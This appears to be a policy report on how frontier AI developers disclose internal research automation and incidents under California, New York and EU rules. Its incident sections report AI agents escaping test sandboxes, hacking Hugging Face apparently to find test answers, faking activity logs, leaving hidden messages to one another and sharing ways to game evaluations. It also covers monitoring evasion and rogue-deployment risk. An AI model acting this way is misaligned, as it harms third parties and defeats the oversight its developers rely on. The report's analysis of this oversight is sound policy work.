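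### Objections to disclosure

Developers' most obvious concern is protecting trade secrets. Figures on computing power, for example, could reveal a new training run long before the product appears. Charnock and colleagues would limit such details to regulators and outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. They also note that some developers already publish related figures, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much a model raises its staff's productivity. These responses work fairly well for the share of changes that experts review, which reveals little about a company's methods, but less well for computing power, because the figure itself is a trade secret.

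Chan and colleagues suggest that confidential reports to governments could give totals for the whole industry. But with so few companies at the frontier, a leaked total might not hide much, because each company could subtract its own figure to get the combined figure for its rivals.

Charnock and colleagues would also keep figures on computing power out of public reports to avoid setting off a race, and they consider the remaining risk minimal. They give no evidence for that judgement. But rivals may learn of a shift towards internal use anyway, from staff who change jobs, so confidential reporting would add little to the existing danger.

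Security is a stronger reason for secrecy. An exact account of a company's monitoring would help anyone trying to evade it. Delaney and colleagues point out that a misbehaving model could use the report this way if it gained access to it. They would put the measures against disloyal employees in a separate confidential annex. Charnock and colleagues say a company can usually describe safely how it trains a model to behave well, but should share the specific safeguards that catch bad behaviour only through secure channels. They add that outside scrutiny can improve security. David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses.

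Companies may also fear embarrassment. Confidentiality is a weaker answer to this concern, because it protects a developer from bad publicity but not from a regulator's disapproval. Charnock and colleagues accept this but argue that companies benefit from finding problems early. They also mention that a company might avoid examining its own practices too closely so that it has nothing bad to disclose. The state laws already allow something like this, because they require companies to summarize only the assessments they have made.

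Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work of reporting to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a process. After that, it could draw on tests and documents it already produces. They didn't estimate the staff time or money involved. The work required would vary greatly between metrics. A finance department could calculate capital share from its existing accounts, while a defect retrospective would need a system to label AI-generated work and people to trace its faults for months afterwards.

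None of this guarantees that the figures are true, since the companies would collect most of them and outsiders would have trouble checking.

### When would a figure call for action?

Even an accurate report would not settle how anyone should respond to it. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have published metrics on automation, but neither has proposed a value at which those metrics would trigger limits. Neither company has said, for example, whether a rise in AI's share of research tasks from 26% to 40% would be a reason to slow down, add reviewers or carry on.

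Choosing a limit is difficult, partly because the same increase in automation can speed up research by very different amounts. By Amdahl's law, if the AI-led share of the work took no time, research could go at most 1 ÷ (1 − share) times as fast as before. Developer X's rise from 1% to 26% would lift that maximum from about 1.01 to 1.35, while a later rise from 95% to 99% would lift it from 20 to 100. The calculation ignores shortages of computing power and the time people spend supervising, and it treats all tasks as equally long. But it shows why Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. A limit based on the size of the increase could catch the rise from 1% to 26% but miss the more important one from 95% to 99%.

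Bodkin and colleagues instead propose a limit based on human understanding. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to the training method, and, at short notice, question the people responsible for it. The staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. Together, they must be able to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made the main decisions. They needn't explain why the trained model behaves as it does, which nobody in the field can fully do.

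If the staff fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, whether internal or external, until the staff can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases.

The auditors would need to examine only a sample. If a fraction p of all projects would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits a quarter give a 99% chance. At 5%, the company would need 90. These figures assume that failures are independent. Finding one failure also doesn't show how common failures are. Auditors could improve their chances of finding one by picking projects where people seem to have paid little attention.

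No frontier laboratory has tried this, and Bodkin and colleagues say their grading rules need testing. Auditors would also have to decide how much understanding is enough. The audits don't measure automation, since a company could hand 90% of its research to AI and pass every audit if its staff understood the results. Passing would be reassuring about oversight, but a government that wanted to know how fast research was moving would still need the other figures.

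The state laws allow a developer to set either kind of limit in its frontier AI framework. It could commit to stop expanding internal use if experts review less than half of its training-pipeline changes, or if its staff fail two audits in a row. It would then have to comply with that commitment or risk a fine, which gives it a reason to leave such numbers out.

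## What have developers disclosed without a legal duty?

The value of a reporting duty depends partly on what officials can already learn from the companies' own publications. Developers have published several of the figures that the state laws leave out. Anthropic has released the most about its own research, and OpenAI somewhat less. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have also let METR examine models and records that the public can't see.

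### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's own research. According to its post on measuring the pace of AI development, the share of work that Claude "leads" (AL4) rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. At that level a person still supervises and approves the results, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person doesn't have to understand the work.

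Anthropic also reports that Claude "collaborates" (AL3) or does more in over 90% of the work. It put 26% of its research at AL4 and none at AL5, so at least 64% must have been at AL3. By August, Claude had a large part in almost all of Anthropic's research. The 26% figure mainly shows how much less people were directing it.

Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, and few companies could spare enough researchers to grade thousands of pieces of work. But a model that reads the record of a task may miss what a researcher worked out before typing the request, so it could give Claude too much credit. If Anthropic used a newer model to rate the August work, a change in the rater's standards could also account for part of the rise. Such errors probably can't explain an increase from under 1% to 26%, but they make the 26% figure less certain. People could check it by rating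 a random sample by hand.

The result also depends on what counts as one task. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to clean some data, then run an experiment on it, then plot the results, and decides after each step what to do next. A rater might put this work at AL3 if it counts as one task, because the researcher directed it closely, but put each step at AL4 if it counts as three. Another company that adopted the scale would have to divide its work in the same way for the two figures to be comparable.

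### Most of the code, but less than twice the pace

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder has reported a share above 90%. But in its system cards, Anthropic has described a much smaller effect on the pace of research. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, it judged the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and its effect on research "in line with current trends".

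Later cards gave estimates of the speed-up. The card for Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, gave 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement). The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Anthropic compares these estimates with a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. It is crossed if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic has said that none of its current models has crossed this threshold.

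The code share and the system cards can both be accurate. Human review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and more code does not always mean more research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes the second point about another of Anthropic's figures, an eightfold rise in merged code. Suppose an engineer used to spend half her time writing code and half on work that AI can't speed up, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, she could finish only twice as many projects. If she merges eight times as much code, much of it must be code that she wouldn't have bothered to write before, such as quick trials of minor ideas. Kwa presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. He had Claude check the mathematics but did not have a second person check it.

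### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

Like a benchmark score, this definition describes what a system can do, not how much work the company gives it. OpenAI's supporting figures are more informative about actual use. Bodkin and colleagues list them as staff productivity, the speed of experiments, the use of coding agents broken down by researcher and type of task, and how often agents succeed or need help on tasks of different lengths.

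The figures on human help are the most revealing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because an intern works under direction. But these tasks are much shorter than those in the definition, and the figure leaves out tasks that agents failed. If agents succeeded on 70% of such tasks (a hypothetical figure), they would have finished fewer than 35% without help.

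A falling intervention rate could mean that agents are becoming more reliable or that people have stopped checking. Bodkin and colleagues add that the rate doesn't distinguish a researcher who understands the code from one who sees it fail and asks for another attempt. Staff have sometimes revealed more than the official metrics show. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name "roon" wrote that staff now have little choice but to have one copy of Astra, the company's flagship model, read what another copy produced. He thought people were still reading the code themselves one or one and a half model generations earlier.

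### Google, Meta and xAI

Bodkin and colleagues cite a figure from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Google, as it does at Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies may not count the same thing. One might include every line an engineer accepts from an autocomplete tool, while another might include only code that an agent wrote from a request.

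Bodkin and colleagues describe published metrics on research automation only from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is weak evidence that Google, Meta and xAI have published nothing similar, because the paper isn't meant to be a full list of companies' disclosures. Charnock and colleagues note that frontier developers, including Google DeepMind, routinely publish scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of research engineering and coding. But they find no standard procedure for reporting on the models that companies use internally. Google and Meta have disclosed more to METR than these public figures contain.

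### METR's review of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, describes a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

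METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it hard to stop. It expected that to change substantially within months.

This question is about loss of control, but to answer it METR had to learn what work the companies gave their agents. In its June progress report, METR (2026) summarised one result as agents doing "significant engineering work" at AI companies. This is third-party evidence of research automation at several developers, though it is much less exact than Anthropic's 26% figure.

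The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. However, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public details could appear in public. It could remove a detail or make it anonymous, and METR told readers a detail was missing only when it judged that detail highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says some interesting supporting details were removed this way with no note in the text.

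Each company could also leave the pilot without anyone announcing it, at any point before it approved its non-public information for release. Readers therefore can't tell from xAI's absence whether it declined, withdrew or was never invited.

METR is candid about how much it relies on good relations with the companies. It avoided inviting comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the assessment. These choices may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part. But a government could not learn from the report which company had automated the most research.

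### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A much more detailed disclosure followed on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR conducted about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

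METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, mainly by assisting researchers rather than working autonomously.

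The estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports three such models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace as before.

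Anthropic staff reported a far larger effect in informal polls. Those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

Even so, Cotra shows how a large gain for each researcher could only double the company's rate of progress. Progress comes from better software, such as improved training methods, and from more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half and computing power grows as before, software must improve three times as fast for progress to double. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.

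Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, and the output of research is proportional to the square root of each:

research output ∝ √labour × √computing power for experiments

Making research two to three times as fast without extra computing power for experiments takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the gain is now around tenfold. That is close to what staff reported, but it depends on assumed proportions as well as METR's uncertain estimate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

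Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold. Her reading fits the policy's wording better than the opposite one, because the policy requires only that the doubling be "plausibly" due to AI. Anthropic could still reply that the confidence interval includes values well below 2. It could also point to METR's estimate of AI's contribution. If AI caused 80% of a 90% increase, it accounts for a 72% increase, or about 1.7 times the earlier pace, which is short of a doubling. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

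METR also compared Anthropic's public claims with what it had seen in private. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

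METR (2026) also criticized Anthropic's evidence in a review of the February risk report. It accepted that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, because the company had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

On 9 November, four days after METR's assessment, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company couldn't say this with confidence after METR's findings. He also points out that METR's headline estimate refers to Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. A system card can therefore be accurate about its model but a poor guide to the company, whose researchers may be using a newer model.

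### How the disclosures compare

| | What it measures | How often | Comparable between companies? | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automation index | Share of research work at each level of the scale | Published September 2026, with figures for February and August | Only if others use the same scale and divide work the same way | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| Code shares from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Share of code that AI writes | Occasional statements | Poorly, because methods of counting may differ | The companies' own counts |
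| Anthropic's system cards and risk reports | Whether AI has sped up research beyond a threshold | Cards with new models; risk reports in February and August 2026 | No, because the threshold is Anthropic's own | METR reviewed the relevant section of both risk reports |
| OpenAI's research-intern post | Length of tasks, success rates and human help | Published September 2026 | No | OpenAI's own measurements |
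| METR's review of four companies | Whether internal agents could escape control | One pilot in February and March 2026 | METR avoided comparisons | METR, but each company controlled its own non-public details |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Pace of progress and AI's contribution to it | August to October 2026 | Covers only Anthropic | METR, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

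Anthropic's 26%, OpenAI's intern and Google's 75% describe different things, so comparing them doesn't show which company has automated more of its research. Tests that outsiders run on public models offer a common standard, but they are becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

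The companies' incentives may also bias the figures in different directions. A high automation index has no downside for Anthropic and may impress investors. But crossing the threshold has consequences, because Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by then, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. These incentives are a reason to give more weight to METR's view of the threshold than to Anthropic's, though they don't show that anyone distorted the numbers.

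### More than the law requires, while it lasts

Anthropic has told the public more about research automation than any of the three sets of rules would require it to tell a regulator. None of them requires developers to report the share of work that AI leads or to estimate how much AI speeds up research. OpenAI's figures on human help also go beyond the legal minimum. An OES official who wanted to understand automation at Anthropic would probably learn more from METR's assessment than from a brief internal-use summary.

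But Anthropic decided how much of that assessment the public could read. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still say that redactions had affected its findings. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

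The risk of speeding up rivals is a fair reason to keep details from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep them confidential. A legal duty could give officials the evidence that METR had to remove, though the state laws don't require the summaries to include it.

Companies can also end voluntary disclosure without breaking any of these laws. People would notice if Anthropic stopped updating its index, but they might not notice if a company withdrew from another METR pilot run on the same terms. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so the companies can't influence it through fees, but it still depends on them for access. Anthropic has promised to host embedded outside evaluators, which would make access more regular, but that promise is also voluntary.

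Some recent announcements are almost impossible to check from outside. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins. Anthropic also decides which work counts as capabilities research and which counts as safety work, which is exempt from the wait.

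One of the most useful recent statements came from a document that Anthropic had to file for investors before its shares began trading on 19 November. In it, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, which makes the admission more credible than one in a blog post. But securities law protects investors, so these filings cover what could affect the value of the shares, and a company that sells no shares to the public doesn't have to file a prospectus.

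## Would incident reports reveal more?

Incident reports could reveal a little more than the internal-use summaries, because an accident can expose how a company runs its agents. Developers choose when to assess risk, but all three sets of rules require them to report certain events within days, whenever they happen. However, the state definitions are so narrow that California officials decided that the best-known AI accident of 2026 didn't meet them. Research agents that work smoothly also never trigger a report.

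### What counts as an incident

In SB 53, the California Legislature lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

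New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

Everything on the list except deception requires actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless someone got hurt. An earlier version of the bill was broader. A California Assembly analysis lists the changes that weakened it, including one that narrowed some incident categories to events that "actually result in harm".

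Deception is therefore the only incident category likely to cover problems in an automated laboratory before anyone is injured. It might cover a research agent that falsified its activity log to hide a forbidden training run, but it would not cover one that openly ruined a month of experiments.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents". Its definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The EU code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how grave an incident must be.

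### What a report must say, and when

California's form has four fields: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. New York's has the same four, according to IRMI, a publisher of guidance on insurance and risk.

The internal-use field would help an official separate accidents inside the company from accidents involving customers. But neither act defines internal use, so a developer might answer "yes" for a safety test, a coding assistant or an agent running experiments overnight. The form has no questions about how many agents were working, how long they worked, or whether anyone was watching them.

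The EU code requires much more. A signatory must report the chain of events, the model involved, the harm, the signatory's own response and an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. It must also report related patterns such as near misses. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) explains that companies must record relevant information before anything goes wrong, because it may be lost or overwritten by the time they notice an incident. A root-cause analysis could easily show that an agent had run unsupervised for three days.

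| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Both states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The developer discovers that risk |
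| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU code, death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code, other serious harm | 15 days | Same |

Developers may amend their reports in both states. The EU code calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident continues and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

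All these deadlines depend on what the company knows, so a developer that monitors its agents badly can report an incident months after it happens without missing a deadline. New York's wording at least makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by putting off a formal decision about whether an event qualifies.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack, which took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible when it announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging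 Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably behind the attack, and told the public the next day.

If the breach had been a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to tell OES. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reported in September. OpenAI has said that it communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026), but that statement doesn't name OES.

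SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets that part of the definition. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

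Evidence published 16 days after Snow spoke makes deception more plausible. METR's independent report of 26 August found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. About 1,200 found the message board the agents were using, and 700 joined the attack.

The remaining condition, a demonstrated increase in catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. It could be argued that the breach still met the condition, because the act requires evidence of increased risk, not a catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just carried out an unsupervised cyberattack together. METR's findings make that argument seem reasonable. But OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make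 every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", so a developer that did not report a similar incident would have some official support.

The AI Office did hear about the breach. A Commission official said OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, had both told the Commission about the incidents before they became public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). If OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and published on 21 July, the Commission probably learned of their role within about a day.

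Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (2026), thinks it probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Herbosch and Bastians, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), argue that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Arnold and Llerena describe only the other as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption wouldn't cover it. It would be much less clear whether a company had to report a similar breach by a model it had never released. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission is investigating both companies, and one question it faces is whether the Act covers models that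 escape from a test.

### A paused model and a Medicare portal

On 20 July, the day before its statement about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused use of another unreleased model. The model had left its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI had already restored internal use of the model by then, so it must have discovered the problem earlier. KQED doesn't say when the event happened or when it was discovered, and doesn't mention any notice to OES or the AI Office.

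This model's behaviour probably didn't meet the state definition. Nobody was hurt, and an agent that posts openly on a public site may be breaking a rule without deceiving anyone. Even if the model had hidden the post from OpenAI's monitoring, the company would still have had to decide whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Under the EU code, the episode would have to amount to a serious cybersecurity breach, and a single unauthorised post probably doesn't.

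If a company stopped using an internal model and then started again, that would show people studying research automation that the company had come to rely on the model enough to bring it back, or at least that it thought it had fixed the fault. Neither state requires an incident report about a pause or a restart. The company's next internal-use summary might mention them, if the company had assessed the risk.

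In another case, an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government received a report on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. Access to a health portal doesn't meet the state definition unless it leads to injury or catastrophic harm, or involves the kind of deception the acts describe. Even if it did qualify, the date of access wouldn't show whether the developer reported late, because a developer that discovered the access on 8 September and reported it two days later would have met even New York's 72-hour limit. The state laws also wouldn't have required the developer to tell Australia, because ordinary incident reports go to OES or the DFS office, not to the victim.

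### Incidents that outsiders found

Independent researchers have uncovered some incidents before the companies disclosed them. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for programmers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Four security researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

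Reuters revealed OpenAI's part in this on 4 September. Three days later, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but wouldn't say when it arrived. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* says the report was about the German site. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported only the Hugging Face breach, not the German site. The spokesperson's quoted words don't specify which incident the report covered, which may explain the conflict. Nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether the report came before or after the Reuters story.

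Researchers also said on 11 September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software library, in May. The Commission told Euractiv that it was in contact with OpenAI about this but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. If OpenAI is right, it probably had nothing to report. But OpenAI made that judgement itself, and the Commission learned of the dispute only because outsiders had found traces of the agents' activity.

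California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, through a portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. Outsiders can report an agent's misbehavior only if it leaves traces somewhere public, and misbehavior confined to a company's own servers leaves none.

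A state investigation has revealed more than the incident rules have. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (NPR, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026), and the attorney general says OpenAI still hasn't given details of dozens of the incidents. Some of the 80 may have been trivial, but no matter how many there were, SB 53 would require reports only on those that met one of its four definitions.

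*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such events. OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena would require reports on unexpected events that show advanced dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was harmed. Such a rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, and perhaps the paused model.

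### What failures show about ordinary work

These incidents do show that OpenAI was running large numbers of agents without close supervision. If people had been following 3,103 agents closely, someone would presumably have noticed them writing to a German website during those seven weeks. NPR reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

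But the incidents don't show how much of OpenAI's research those agents did. The agents in the Hugging Face case were taking a test. On the German site, some of them exchanged ways to finish evaluation tasks faster, according to Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* (2026). A company could run thousands of agents through tests while its researchers still designed every experiment themselves. Counts like these also include only the agents that left traces, so they give a minimum for the number running.

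The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret without the number of test runs. Eighty losses of control would be one per 100 runs if there were 8,000 runs, but one per 100,000 if there were 8 million.

The lack of a report is even less informative. Suppose that one in every 10,000 AI-led research tasks at Developer X, the invented company, causes a reportable incident. The company would have a 99% chance of a year without one at January's rate of 10 AI-led tasks a month, and a 73% chance at June's rate of 260 a month. An official who received no incident reports for a year would learn almost nothing about which rate was the true one.

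Incidents could even become rarer as automation increased, because a company might hand more research to its agents as they became more reliable. If the agents always did as they were told, a company could automate all its research without ever filing an incident report.

New York's DFS office could use its rule-making power to make each report more useful by asking how many agents were running, what work they were doing, how long they had gone without supervision, and how many similar runs had ended normally. But widening the definition of an incident would probably take a new law. Until then, the office could ask these questions only after a model had hurt someone or deceived its developer in a way that met the act's test.

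## Who can read the reports, and who can check them?

OES can pass incident reports to the governor or the legislature, but it isn't clear that it can share internal-use summaries with anyone outside the office. New York's DFS office will have more freedom to share its summaries. Of the three, only the EU's AI Office has an explicit power to demand the evidence behind a report. None of them has to tell the public what it learns about research automation.

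### California's readers

Developers file their summaries through a secure online portal that also takes incident reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Under section 22757.13, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, OES must limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information". The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets journalists and others request state documents. If a reporter asked for the July summary from the invented company Developer X, OES could refuse, and the need-to-know rule suggests it would have to.

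The same section lets OES and the attorney general send only two kinds of reports, those about critical safety incidents and those from employees, to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The legislature probably left out internal-use summaries on purpose, because the section mentions them by name elsewhere. Kwon and Casper, however, treat this as a power to share reports in general.

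The power could also arguably be read more widely. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to send a compliant summary, and would struggle to prove the case without reading what the developer sent. The phrase "personnel with a specific need to know" also isn't limited to people who work at OES. OES could therefore probably show a summary to the state's lawyers in an enforcement case. It would have more trouble justifying sending regular copies to a legislative committee that wanted to follow research automation.

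Starting on 1 January 2027, OES will send legislators an annual report. The statute requires it to contain anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents that OES has reviewed. The state's listing, the Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, describes the report in the same way, and neither description mentions internal-use summaries. The attorney general must send a separate yearly report on what employees have disclosed. OES could include the number of summaries it had received without revealing any secrets, but it doesn't have to.

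For now, outsiders can't tell whether the duty is working. The portal's web page doesn't give the number of filings, and in August 2026 the state's listing showed no annual report, as expected before the first deadline. Neither shows whether any developer has filed a summary or whether an official has read one or acted on it. This isn't evidence that companies have ignored the law, because the public would see just as little if OES were receiving detailed summaries every quarter and studying them closely.

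### How internal use became confidential

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the public read more. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists how legislators had narrowed the bill to "address opposition concerns". One change removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and had companies send confidential summaries to OES instead. Legislators had also dropped a provision, described in the committee's July analysis, for the attorney general to publish a yearly summary of all incident and employee reports.

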